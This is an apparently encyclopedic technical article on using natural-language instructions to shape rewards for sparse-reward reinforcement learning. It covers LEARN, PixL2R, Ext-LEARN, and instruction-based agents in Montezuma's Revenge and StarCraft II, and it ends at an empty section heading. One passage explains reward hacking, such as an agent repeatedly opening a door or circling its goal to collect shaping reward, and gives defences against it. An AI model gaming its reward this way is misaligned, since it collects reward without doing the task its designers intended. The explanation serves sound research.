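# Natural language reward shaping for sparse-reward reinforcement learning

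## Sparse rewards and what language can add

Natural language reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many tasks give a reward only once the agent has finished them, and an agent that starts out acting at random may need a very long time to finish even once. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress. In the language version, those rewards are based on a text, such as an instruction ("climb down the ladder"), a list of stages or a description of the task. A program compares the text with the agent's behaviour and gives a reward when the two seem to match. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) argued that designing intermediate rewards by hand is slow and difficult, whereas people with no training in the field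 can write an instruction. However, the program has to work out what the words refer to, and it will sometimes be wrong.

### A key, a door and a goal

Door Key is a small grid world in MiniGrid, an open-source library of such environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square behind it. The rules here follow the foundation's *Door Key* documentation.

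The state is the full situation at one moment: where the agent stands, which way it faces, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. At each step, the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object or toggle the door. The library adds two more actions that have no use in this grid. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and learning changes those probabilities.

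After each action the environment returns a reward r, and the agent tries to maximise the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards worth less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.83 if it arrives on the 20th step and about 0.37 if it arrives on the 100th. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Together, these pieces form a Markov decision process. Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language*, write it as the tuple ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, where S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Door Key departs from this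 slightly because the agent sees only a 7×7 patch of cells in front of it, so it may need a memory to keep track of a key that has dropped out of view.

The task reward is the reward that defines the task. In Door Key, it equals 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) when the agent reaches the green square, and 0 if time runs out first. A task reward is sparse if, like this one, it is zero on almost every step.

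### How rarely chance succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent acting at random picks up the key in one episode out of 20, opens the door in one out of 20 of those, and reaches the goal in one out of 20 of those. The chances multiply, so the agent finishes about once in 8,000 episodes. The odds of producing one exact solution are far lower. If the shortest solution in some layout takes 16 actions, an agent that picks uniformly among the seven actions produces that sequence about once in 33 trillion attempts (7¹⁶). That figure overstates the difficulty of the task, because many routes lead to the goal and a wrong turn in the grid only delays the agent.

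Now suppose the agent also gets a reward for picking up the key and for opening the door, and that one reward is enough to learn each stage. It then needs roughly 20 episodes per stage, or 60 in all. Real agents need many successes per stage, so the saving is unlikely to be this large in practice, but the case for shaping is that intermediate rewards can turn a product of waiting times into a sum.

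In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) measured the same effect on a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent must choose correctly between two actions at each of N states, one mistake sends it back to the start, and only the last state gives a reward. Random play needs on the order of 2^N steps to see the first reward. When Salimans and Chen started each episode near the end of a recorded solution and moved the starting point back as the agent improved, the number of steps needed grew with N². For N = 20, ignoring constants, that is a few hundred steps rather than about a million. This method needs a recorded solution and an environment that can restart from any chosen state. A shaping reward needs neither, but it does need a reliable way to recognise progress.

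### Why an agent that never succeeds learns nothing

With common algorithms, the agent learns nothing until its first success. Policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, raise the probability of each action in proportion to how far the episode's return exceeded a baseline, usually an estimate of the average return. If every episode returns 0, the baseline settles at 0, and so every adjustment is 0. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the reward plus the estimated value of what follows, ends up copying zeros from one state to the next.

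In *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) trained a standard policy gradient agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge for more than 200 million frames, and it still scored 0.

The same problem arises in training language models, where the task reward often only marks a finished answer as correct or incorrect. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes four training methods, and in all of them a prompt with no correct attempt contributes no gradient. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small language model a path-finding puzzle that it never solved, then tried several methods meant for such cases. Two of these reward each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success, estimated by completing the attempt many times. These rewards depend on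 the model's own successes, so they become sparse when successes are rare. Here no completion succeeded, and every step earned zero.

Text can break that circle, because the information it gives about the task does not depend on the agent having solved it. But a non-zero signal is not enough. When Prakash and Buvanesh used a more capable model for the playouts, between 50% and 60% of the step rewards became non-zero, yet training still failed, and the answers often collapsed into repeated characters. They suspect that the helper model's behaviour was too different from the learner's. Mixing in easier puzzles did work, but not all easier puzzles helped. Those with just two branches taught the model to check two branches and stop. This result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, so I wouldn't rely on the details, but the same concern applies to any intermediate reward. It has to reinforce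 behaviour that the agent can already produce occasionally and that the full task uses.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a more successful case, on programming problems that a model had never fully solved. Training first rewarded the model for the fraction of tests its program passed. After this warm-up, the model still passed all the tests less than 1% of the time, but that was often enough for training on the all-or-nothing reward to bring it close to complete success.

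### Adding the language-based reward

A shaping reward is an extra reward that the builder adds during training to guide learning and that is not part of the task. When a program computes it from a text and the agent's behaviour, it is a language-based reward. The agent then trains on the total:

R_total = R_task + λ·R_lang

R_task is the task reward, R_lang is the language-based reward, and λ is the weight on R_lang. Goyal and colleagues use this form and choose λ by trying values on other tasks. They point out that only the reward changes, so the method works with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Only R_task measures the trained agent's performance.

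Adding a reward can also do harm. If λ·R_lang gives 0.1 whenever the door opens in Door Key, the agent can open and close the door 20 times and collect 2 before discounting, more than twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal. Collecting reward without accomplishing the intended task is called reward hacking. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) cites an older example, in which an agent learned to ride a bicycle in circles around its goal because it kept receiving the shaping reward. ELLA's method rewards each subtask (a simpler task, named in language, whose completion may help with the main one) at most once per episode. Another defence, potential-based shaping, bases the reward on changes in a progress score, so going in a circle earns no net reward.

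An extra reward can help early in training and hurt later, even when the agent doesn't exploit it. Kaplan and colleagues tried a hand-coded bonus in the game Breakout for keeping the paddle under the ball. Early on, the agent with the bonus scored more than three times as much as one without it. After 36,000 training iterations their scores were level, and after 100,000 the agent with the bonus was worse. Kaplan and colleagues note that staying under the ball is a poor strategy once the ball moves faster than the paddle. The agent also needed little help in Breakout, because the game rewards every broken brick, and shaping is most useful when the task reward is sparse.

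### Other places where language can enter

Text can also be an input to the policy. If the instruction is "go to the red ball" in one episode and "go to the blue box" in the next, an agent that cannot read it cannot know what to do. Luketina and colleagues call such problems language-conditional, and call a problem language-assisted when the agent could solve it without text but learns faster with it. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still sorts earlier work this way. Door Key is clearly language-assisted. Its mission text is the same in every episode ("use the key to open the door and then get to the goal"), so the policy can ignore it, but a designer can still use it to build a shaping reward.

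Text can also supply the task reward itself. When the environment provides no reward, a learned model may judge whether the agent has fulfilled the instruction, and that judgment serves as the task reward. Mistakes matter much more in this case, because if the model wrongly classifies a closed door as open, the agent is counted as having succeeded. With a shaping reward, the environment still defines success, so the same mistake mostly just lengthens training, provided that λ is modest and the agent cannot collect the shaping reward repeatedly.

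Many systems combine these uses. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, reward the agent for completing the current instruction and also give that instruction to the policy as input. If such an agent outperforms one that has no text, we can't tell from that comparison alone how much of the gain came from the reward.

### Grounding, and what instructions leave out

Before a program can reward an agent for following the instruction "pick up the key", it must link "key" to something in the state and "pick up" to something the agent does, which is called grounding. In MiniGrid the link can be a lookup, because the environment stores each cell as a code for object, colour and condition. In a video game the program has only pixels, so it must learn from examples to recognise a key or a snake.

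Grounding each word correctly doesn't supply the steps that people leave out because they seem obvious. Goyal and colleagues give the instruction "Jump over the snake", but an agent on the far side of the room must first walk to the snake. The Door Key mission similarly doesn't mention picking up the key, so a reward that followed it literally would give the agent nothing for the first thing it has to learn.

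Instructions are also ambiguous. People may describe the same behaviour in different words, such as "jump" or "hop", or in different amounts of detail, such as "Collect the key" or a list of every ladder on the way there. Two correct descriptions of the same behaviour may therefore earn different rewards.

### The two main test beds

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1980s Atari game in which the player explores a pyramid, avoiding skulls and crabs and collecting keys and other objects. The first level has 24 rooms, and the first reward is a key in the first room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how the player must climb down a ladder, cross by a pole to a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach the key. Kaplan and colleagues wrote out this route as seven instructions. According to Salimans and Chen, random play earns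 a reward about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 on Montezuma's Revenge using one recorded game and no text, so the game is useful here for comparing the same agent with and without language. That comparison is weakened by the fact that the rooms never change, which lets an agent do well by memorising. When Salimans and Chen made their agent repeat its previous action at random a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000.

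BabyAI (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) generates grid rooms in MiniGrid instead of using fixed layouts, and pairs them with instructions in a synthetic subset of English, such as "put a ball next to the blue door". Its 19 levels range from one room with a single object to a nine-room maze, and the agent receives no reward until it has completed the whole instruction. These instructions also leave steps implicit, so an agent may have to find a key that the sentence never mentions. But a fixed grammar generates every sentence and a program checks whether the agent has fulfilled it, so the platform tests how agents handle incomplete instructions far better than how they handle the variety of human wording. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the underlying library is now widely used.

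BabyAI also gives a sense of sample efficiency, meaning how little interaction an agent needs to reach a given performance. These are the numbers of episodes that reinforcement learning without shaping needed to reach 99% success in a single room, next to the average length of a solution by the platform's scripted expert:

| Task | Expert's steps | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, other objects all grey boxes | 5.8 | 16,000–17,000 |
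| Go to the red ball among varied objects | 5.4 | 261,000–334,000 |
| Put one named object next to another | 12.4 | 2.2–2.7 million |

The first two tasks take about the same number of steps, but the one with varied objects needed at least 15 times as many episodes. Rare success can hardly explain the difference. In that task, the agent also had to learn to tell the red ball from everything else, and a reward for progress helps with that only indirectly.

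### What a builder has to decide

The designer first chooses the text, which can be a single instruction, a narration that lists the stages in order, or a general description of the task. More detailed text creates more opportunities for reward, but also for error. The designer then grounds the text, using hand-written rules where the environment exposes its objects and a trained model where it does not. The program can give a reward at every step for behaviour that resembles the text, or only when a subtask is complete. The size of λ needs care even in the small grid, where a success on the last allowed step earns only 0.1, so a bonus of 0.1 would be just as large.

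For Door Key, a reasonable first attempt would be to write "pick up the key, open the door, go to the green square", read the key and door codes directly from the grid, and give a shaping reward of 0.05 for each of the first two stages, once per episode. To check it, the builder would train the same agent with λ = 0, compare the task reward of the two over several random seeds, and look through the recorded episodes for shaping rewards given when the agent had not done what the text described.

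## Rewarding actions that match one instruction: LEARN

LEARN (the LanguagE-Action Reward Network), which Goyal, Niekum and Mooney published in 2019, rewards an agent when the mix of actions it has taken fits an instruction. To reward an agent in Montezuma's Revenge for jumping over a skull, a program would normally have to find the skull among the pixels first, but LEARN uses only the agent's actions and ignores the screen. For the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left", Goyal and colleagues say that three steps left, a jump and three more steps left should earn a high reward, while three steps right, two up and two left should earn a low one.

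LEARN first trains a neural network on human play to predict whether a set of actions matches a text. An agent then trains on a new task with one fixed instruction, and the network's score supplies the language-based reward. Researchers now mostly start from large pretrained models instead of training a small network for one game, so LEARN is mainly of historical interest. It's still a good example to study because each part is simple enough to check by hand.

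### From human play to training examples

Goyal and colleagues cut 20 recordings of people playing the game, taken from the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset, into 2,708 three-second clips. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote the 6,870 descriptions in the final dataset, about two and a half per clip. Many of the descriptions are rough. Cao, Anugundanahalli Ramachandra and Yu (2023) reused the dataset in *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and quoted examples such as "go to upstaird" and "RUN STRIGHT TOWRADS LADDER".

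A program picks two moments in a recording at random and calculates the fraction of steps between them on which the player took each of eight actions. The network receives these eight fractions, called an action-frequency vector, instead of the actions in sequence. In the first sequence above, the agent moves left on six steps out of seven and jumps on one, so the vector has 0.86 for left, 0.14 for jump and 0 for the other six actions.

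A positive example pairs a vector with a description written for that stretch of play. Goyal's doctoral dissertation proposal, *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, describes two ways of making negative examples. Either the description is replaced with another drawn at random from the rest of the data, or the player's actions are replaced with a random vector.

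Random vectors and swapped descriptions probably teach the network different things. The network could reject many random vectors without using the text, just by learning what human play looks like. Only the swapped descriptions force it to compare the words with the actions, but they also add labeling errors. Players often walk left, so a swapped description such as "go left" may fit the clip, and the network still learns to call the pair unrelated.

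Goyal and colleagues used 14 of the first level's 24 rooms to train the network and kept the other 10 for validation and testing, so the agent later had to solve tasks in rooms absent from the training data. This split is a less demanding test than it sounds, because a network that is given only actions can't memorise what a room looks like.

### The classifier

The network has one branch for the actions and one for the text. The action branch passes the eight fractions through three layers of learned weights. For the text branch, Goyal and colleagues tried three encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers:

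- InferSent, a pretrained model that turns a whole sentence into 4,096 numbers. They left it unchanged and trained only a layer that shrinks its output.
- GloVe, a set of pretrained vectors for single words, with a recurrent network on top that reads the words in order and that they trained themselves.
- The same recurrent network with word vectors that start out random, so that all knowledge of language has to come from the game descriptions.

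The pretrained encoders contain more knowledge of English, and the last one can adapt most freely to the way people talk about this game. The network then joins the outputs of the two branches and passes them through more layers to produce two probabilities that add up to 1: p_R, that the actions and the text are related, and p_U, that they are unrelated.

### Turning the score into a reward

While the agent trains, a program keeps a running action-frequency vector f_t of everything the agent has done since the episode began. The potential function, which scores how promising the agent's behaviour looks so far, is the difference between the two probabilities:

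φ(f_t) = p_R(f_t) − p_U(f_t)

It runs from −1 (certainly unrelated) to 1 (certainly related). The language-based reward is the discounted new potential minus the old one:

R_lang = γ·φ(f_t) − φ(f_{t−1})

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.99 and a step to the left raises p_R from 0.70 to 0.75. Then φ rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the agent receives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.095. If the next action leaves φ at 0.5, the reward is −0.005. If it returns φ to 0.4, the reward is 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.104, so the total reward for the rise and fall is slightly negative. Goyal and colleagues prove that adding this reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

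Because f_t covers the whole episode, each new action changes it less as time passes. An agent's first jump raises the share of jumps from 0 to 0.1 if it is the 10th action, but only to 0.005 if it is the 200th. In the second case, φ will usually barely change. LEARN can therefore guide an agent strongly at the start of an episode, but only weakly near the end of a long one.

Goyal and colleagues chose the text encoder, like the weight λ, by comparing options on other tasks. The example command in the paper's public code, prasoongoyal's *rl-learn*, sets λ to 1.0. At that weight, a swing of φ from −1 to 1 would give a shaping reward of almost 2, nearly twice the reward for finishing the task. Swings that large are likely only in the first few steps, while the vector still changes quickly.

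### The experiment

Goyal and colleagues defined 15 tasks in Montezuma's Revenge. In each, the agent must get from a fixed starting point to a fixed goal, interacting with some of the objects on the way. The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. For each task, they recorded one reference solution and had workers write three descriptions of it, such as "jump up to get the item and go to the right". The agent received rewards based on the descriptions but had no access to the recording.

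The agent trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm, for 500,000 steps per run. Each combination of task and description had 10 runs, for a total of 450 runs with language. The comparison agent trained in the same way on the task reward alone.

Averaged over all tasks, the agent with language completed 1,529 episodes and the agent without it completed 903. That is 69% more successes, though Goyal and colleagues report 60%. The agent with language reached 903 after 358,464 steps, 28% fewer than the other agent took, which Goyal describes in the proposal as a 30% speed-up.

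Task 4 accounts for most of that average gain. According to plots in Cao and colleagues, the agent succeeded at it almost 12,000 times with language and about 6,000 times without. Averaged over 15 tasks, the extra successes add about 400 to the mean, out of a total gain of 626. Without task 4, the means would be roughly 780 with language and 540 without, a gain of about 45%. Task 4 must be very short, since 12,000 successes in 500,000 steps leave only about 42 steps for each. By contrast, the agent with language succeeded about 90 times on task 6.

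The results for individual tasks are therefore better evidence than the mean. To measure learning speed, Goyal and colleagues plotted successes against steps and took the area under the curve, which is larger when successes come earlier. By this measure, language helped significantly on 11 tasks, made no significant difference on three and hurt on one. To measure the final policy, they stopped the learning and counted successes over another 10,000 steps. The agent with language did better on eight tasks, with no significant difference on the other seven. So on at least three tasks, language sped up learning without a detectable difference in the final policy, which is roughly what you'd hope for from a shaping reward.

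These tasks are much easier than the full game. The baseline succeeds 903 times on average, so it can find the goal without language on at least some of them. The experiment shows that language can speed up learning in such cases, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where the agent would otherwise never succeed.

### Which words the network linked to which actions

The instruction stays the same throughout a run, so the score varies only with the eight fractions. In effect, the instruction determines which proportions of actions score well, and the agent earns reward by moving towards them.

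To find out what those preferences were, Goyal and colleagues recorded the action-frequency vector and the network's prediction at every training step, then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each action's frequency and the prediction. A value near 1 means that the prediction tends to rise when the agent uses the action more, and a value near −1 means that it tends to fall. Their examples include "go to the left and then go down the ladder" and "move to the left and go under the skulls". If the network has grounded the words, the left action should correlate with the prediction under both descriptions, and the down action should correlate more strongly when the text mentions the ladder.

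Goyal and colleagues conclude that the network discovers a mapping between language and actions, but the correlations are indirect evidence. The eight shares always add up to 1, so an agent that goes left more must do something else less. A negative correlation for "right" may only result from a positive one for "left".

A word like "jump" is difficult for any method that only counts actions. An agent often needs just one well-timed jump to clear an enemy or reach an object, so jumps make up a small share of its actions even in a perfect run. If the network gives a high score for a large share of jumps, it encourages the agent to hop on the spot. If it has learned from human play that jumps are rare, it may hardly reward them at all. Neither helps the agent jump at the right moment. "Left" is much easier, because an agent that has to go left usually has to press left repeatedly.

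### What the action counts leave out

An action-frequency vector doesn't record the order of actions. Going left and then down the ladder gives the same vector as going down the ladder and then left, although only one of these may be possible in the room. If an instruction has several stages, the vector can't show which stage the agent has reached.

LEARN's record of the agent's actions also leaves out the objects involved. "Go towards the key" and "go towards the skull" are meant to produce opposite outcomes, but they require the same actions if the key and the skull are both on the left. LEARN can't distinguish jumping over the skull from jumping into it. Goyal suggests that the method worked anyway because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. An agent next to a ladder can do little except climb it, so the action usually identifies the object. The fixed starting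 points probably help too, because a preference for going left is useful if the goal is always on the left. Both conditions are much weaker in BabyAI, where the ELLA experiments later used LEARN as a baseline.

Goyal adds a third limitation, which matters most for robots. Counting actions only works when the list of possible actions is short. A robot arm's action is a set of continuous numbers, such as how far to move in each direction, so the arm may never repeat one exactly.

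### PixL2R: scoring camera images

*PixL2R* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020), the successor to LEARN, replaced the action counts with camera images and the video game with Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm presses buttons, opens windows and turns taps. Each action consists of four continuous numbers, three for the position of the hand and one for the force of the grip. Goyal and colleagues put several objects on the table at once, so that an agent with only a sparse reward might have to try one after another to find the right one.

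They chose 13 tasks and made 100 scenes for each, with the objects placed at random. For each of the 1,300 scenes, they trained a separate policy on Meta-World's hand-designed reward and recorded one video of the policy completing the task. Workers on Mechanical Turk then wrote 520 descriptions, about 40 per task, using a vocabulary of only 264 words. Most descriptions mentioned only the object the robot handled, so one description could serve for all 100 scenes of a task. The labels are imperfect here too, and the published samples list both "Close the door" and "Open the door" for the same task.

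PixL2R uses video from three camera angles because the arm can block any one camera's view of an object. An image network encodes the frames from each camera, and a recurrent network processes the combined frames in order. Another recurrent network processes the description. The final layers compare the video with the description and produce a score between −1 and 1.

Goyal and colleagues choose negative examples more cleverly than in LEARN. When a scene contains several objects, they pair the video with the description of a task for a different object on the table. With randomly chosen descriptions, the network could do well just by checking whether the named object was there. Here the named object is present in both the matching and the mismatched pair, so the network has to identify which object the robot is using.

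They also had to deal with unfinished behaviour. During training, the agent needs a reward long before it completes the task, but the first second of a video may fit several descriptions equally well. A classifier that has to answer "related" or "unrelated" this early gets punished for what is really a guess. So Goyal and colleagues had the network predict a number that grows with time. For the first l frames of a video with L frames, the target is:

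s · l / L

where s is 1 if the description matches and −1 if it doesn't. Halfway through a matching video the target is 0.5, and halfway through a mismatched one it is −0.5. A wrong sign near the start costs little, and one near the end costs a lot. This score serves directly as φ, and the reward keeps LEARN's form of discounted new potential minus old potential.

They had three new test scenes for each of the 13 tasks, 39 in all. They first trained agents on the sparse reward alone and on the hand-designed reward alone, with 15 random seeds each, and kept only the 16 scenes where the hand-designed reward gave significantly more successes. They reasoned that the task in the other 23 was probably either easy enough without help or too hard to learn in 500,000 steps.

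On the selected scenes, adding PixL2R to the sparse reward significantly improved performance (p = 0.007). Adding it to the hand-designed reward raised the mean number of successes by 60%, from 79.4 to 126.9 (p = 0.034). The second result is more surprising because the hand-designed reward already guides the robot at every step. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the hand-designed reward's settings were poorly tuned.

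The selection of scenes makes these results harder to interpret. If the runs used to choose the scenes also served as the baselines, the selection partly favored scenes where the sparse-reward runs were unlucky and the hand-designed-reward runs were lucky. That would exaggerate the first gain and understate the second. In any case, the results apply to scenes where more guidance was already known to help. Success also remained uncommon. Episodes lasted at most 500 steps, so each run had at least 1,000 episodes, and even 127 successes is less than 13% of them.

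Goyal and colleagues then changed one part of the system at a time, always on top of the hand-designed reward:

| Reward | Mean successes | p-value against the hand-designed reward alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed reward alone | 79.4 | – |
| With PixL2R | 126.9 | 0.034 |
| PixL2R, last frame only | 133.5 | 0.011 |
| PixL2R, ignoring word order | 138.3 | 0.0004 |
| PixL2R, ignoring frame order | 78.4 | 0.96 |
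| PixL2R, one camera | 100.4 | 0.38 |
| PixL2R, related/unrelated classifier | 102.0 | 0.64 |

Word order made no useful difference, because the descriptions are so short and simple that the words alone are normally enough to identify the task. Averaging the frames removed the entire benefit, while using only the last frame worked well. Goyal and colleagues explain that an unordered set of frames doesn't show which way the robot is moving, but neither does a single frame. A simpler explanation is that the reward depends mostly on where the arm is now, which averaging blurs. Goyal and colleagues caution that the last frame may not be enough in an environment where it shows only part of the situation.

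They also measured how strongly each word affected the score. In "push the green button", "green" and "button" had the largest effect and "push" had about half as much, because pushing is the only thing the robot can do with the button. In "turn on the faucet", "turn on" mattered as much as the object, because the robot can turn a tap either way. This fits the explanation for LEARN's success in Montezuma's Revenge. When each object allows only one interaction, the object and the action carry much the same information, so a model needs only one of them.

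PixL2R fixed the problems with objects and continuous actions, but it needed a lot of data, with 100 videos per task. It was tested on new scenes and descriptions, but only for the 13 tasks it was trained on. Goyal and colleagues expect the network to work on other tasks only if the objects and words are similar to those in its training data. PixL2R also handles only a single instruction, and they propose extending it to a series by moving to the next instruction once the score is high enough.

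### Ext-LEARN: video in Montezuma's Revenge

Three years after PixL2R, Cao and colleagues reused LEARN's game and dataset but replaced the action counts with video. Their system, Ext-LEARN, samples 15 evenly spaced frames from each 150-frame clip. A pretrained image encoder converts the frames into vectors, and BERT, a pretrained language model, does the same for the words. Both encoders stay fixed. Two small transformers (networks that let every item in a sequence influence every other) process the frames and the words separately, and Ext-LEARN averages the output of each. A final network uses the two averages to predict whether the video and the text match.

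Cao and colleagues used descriptions of different parts of the same recording as negative examples. They report that Ext-LEARN averaged about 1,750 successes after 500,000 steps, compared with about 1,500 for LEARN, and that it reached LEARN's total after about 420,000 steps. That would be around 17% more successes, or 16% fewer steps for the same number of successes.

This is weak evidence that video is better. Cao and colleagues give no significance test for the difference, and task 4 again has a large influence, accounting for roughly half of the gain in the mean. Their plots show about 14,000 successes on that task for Ext-LEARN and 12,000 for LEARN. On task 6, the numbers are 120 and 90. The paper is also inconsistent about its data. It gives the number of training pairs as 12,000 in one place and 160,000 in another, and the number of successes for the agent without language as about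 800 in the text and 850 under a figure. Goyal and colleagues had reported 903 for that agent.

Ext-LEARN classified 67% of pairs correctly and LEARN about 82%, yet Ext-LEARN produced the better agent. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to LEARN's separate phase of supervised training, but Ext-LEARN has such a phase too. The negative examples are a better explanation. LEARN's include random action vectors, which should be easy to reject, while Ext-LEARN has to distinguish two moments from the same recording, where the same player may be in the same room. If that explanation is right, the two percentages come from different tests and can't be compared. A high score on either test also doesn't guarantee a useful reward, because an exploring agent does many things that no human player in the dataset did.

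Cao and colleagues say they use the model's probabilities to design the intermediate rewards, but they don't give a formula. LEARN's proof about the optimal policy depends on rewarding changes in the score, so it applies to their Ext-LEARN only if that method also rewards changes.

### What replaced these networks

LEARN, PixL2R and Ext-LEARN all need people to describe recordings from the environment in which the agent will train. Later systems reduce this work. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys later reward models, many of which rely on pretrained models that connect images with text. Some use such a model without further training, while others train it to estimate how far a task has advanced. *ReWiND* (2025) is a close counterpart to PixL2R that also uses Meta-World, but it trains its reward model on 20 tasks with only five demonstrations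 each, then tests it on eight other tasks.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) still uses LEARN's shaping formula, which rewards the agent with the discounted new potential minus the old one. Instead of LEARN's networks, it derives the potential from a pretrained model that compares pairs of images and picks the one closer to a written goal. This removes the need to collect descriptions of recorded play.

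Montezuma's Revenge is also still in use, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) counts it among the most challenging Atari exploration benchmarks. Grounding words in the game's pixels is still difficult enough that some researchers avoid it. For example, *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the situation in the first room to its planner with five hand-defined facts, four about the agent's location and one about the key.

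## Rewarding the steps that a text lays out

LEARN and PixL2R use only one instruction at a time. With a narration, a program tracks the current step and tests after each action whether the agent has completed it. If so, the agent gets a bonus and the program moves to the next step. The test is the hard part, because one mistake can leave the program checking for the wrong step for the rest of the episode.

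### A command list for Montezuma's Revenge

Kaplan and colleagues wrote a list of 60 steps that leads through eight rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Each step is one of 18 commands, such as "Climb down the ladder" and "Use the key". The first room takes 21 steps, because the agent has to fetch the key and bring it back to a door.

A trained network with one branch for images and one for text tests whether the agent has completed a step. The image branch converts two frames of the game into 10 numbers, and the text branch converts the step's command into another 10. The program then calculates the dot product of the two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding the results. If the total is positive, the program marks the command as completed. For example, if each list had only two numbers, (0.8, −0.5) for the frames and (1.0, 0.2) for the command, the total would be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7,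 and the agent would get its bonus.

Kaplan and colleagues took the training examples from several of their own playthroughs and wrote code to locate objects on the screen and determine which commands each pair of frames satisfied. On a separate playthrough, the network had an error rate of about 0.2%. The rate stayed low when they removed the second room from the training data, but it is an average over all the rooms, so the error rate in the second room could still be high.

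Word order mattered in their tests, unlike in PixL2R's. On sentences about Breakout, a network that ignored word order did barely better than one that ignored the screen, because "The ball is to the right of the paddle" contains the same words as "The paddle is to the right of the ball". Recurrent networks were wrong only about 4% of the time.

The agent trained with A3C, a policy gradient algorithm that plays many copies of the game in parallel. A3C had scored 0 without instructions. With the command list, the agent scored 500 after 10 million frames, while the best of seven other published agents had 76 at that point. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, compared with 2,500 for the top entry on a public leaderboard. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons aren't equal, since only their agent had instructions. They also cite an agent with an exploration bonus and no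 text whose best run reached 6,600 after 100 million frames.

Their preliminary experiment is a more useful comparison. The agent earned bonuses for reaching hand-picked locations in the first room. It reached a mean score of 400 and consistently got out of the room, where the list of locations ended. So well-placed bonuses were enough to get the agent started, even without language. Language lets a person write a new list without writing new code, but Kaplan and colleagues first needed detection code for every command to train the network.

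### Narrations in StarCraft II

Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded Natural Language Commands*, compared a narration directly with hand-coded bonuses for the same steps. They used BuildMarines, a small task within the strategy game StarCraft II. The agent has to build supply depots and barracks before it can train soldiers called marines, and it gets a task reward only for each marine. The narration has five steps:

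1. "select a worker unit"
2. "build a supply depot"
3. "build the marine barracks"
4. "click on the barracks"
5. "train a marine unit"

They had introduced the test for a completed step in a companion paper, *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019). It uses a mutual embedding, which means that one network turns the game state into a point and another turns the command into a point in the same space. Each point has 256 coordinates. Training moves a command close to the states that fulfil it and away from other states. For each pair, it minimises

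(‖X_s − X_c‖ − y)²

where X_s is the point for the state, X_c is the point for the command, and the bars stand for the distance between them. The label y marks whether the two match. For the formula to pull matching pairs together, y has to be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. In the companion paper, Waytowich and colleagues set the threshold at 0.5, halfway between the two targets. At a distance of 0.3 the command counts as completed, and at 0.7 it doesn't.

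They collected training data by letting a random agent play and labeling the states with hand-written rules. One rule was that if the number of screen pixels belonging to supply depots increased, the agent had just built one. The dataset had 50,000 matching pairs, 50,000 mismatched pairs and 50,000 states that fit none of the commands. The model classified 95.6% of the training data correctly but only 80.4% of the test data. This is a modest result, because about two-thirds of the data are non-matches and a model that always answered "no" would be right that often. Some of the visible errors confused building a depot with building barracks, which look similar in the game.

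When the distance falls below the threshold, the agent gets a bonus and the program moves to the next command. Waytowich and colleagues trained three A3C agents for 90 million steps each. One had only the task reward, another got bonuses from the hand-written rules used to label the training data, and the narration agent got bonuses from the mutual embedding.

The agent without shaping built 10 to 12 marines per episode early on, but later only about five. The agent with hand-written rules quickly reached 30 to 35 and stayed there. The narration agent started at 25 to 30, improved slowly, and overtook the rule-based agent after about 70 million steps. Waytowich and colleagues conclude that narration outperforms traditional shaping.

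This conclusion is too strong, because the narration agent also received the points for the current state and command as inputs to its policy, and the rule-based agent did not. The embedding learned to imitate the rules and made mistakes, so its bonuses were probably worse than the rule-based ones. The extra inputs are a more likely reason for the late advantage. A fair test would give both agents the current command.

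Waytowich and colleagues also trained an agent with five commands that the embedding had never seen, including "construct a supply depot" and "prepare a marine unit". It built about 25 to 30 marines, fewer than with the original wording but far more than without shaping. The new commands only replace a verb or a short phrase, so the result shows some tolerance for synonyms, but not that the embedding could recognise a new kind of step. Even a synonym could cause trouble, as "choose a worker unit" landed in a region where the embedding didn't clearly separate the steps.

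### Rewards from game manuals

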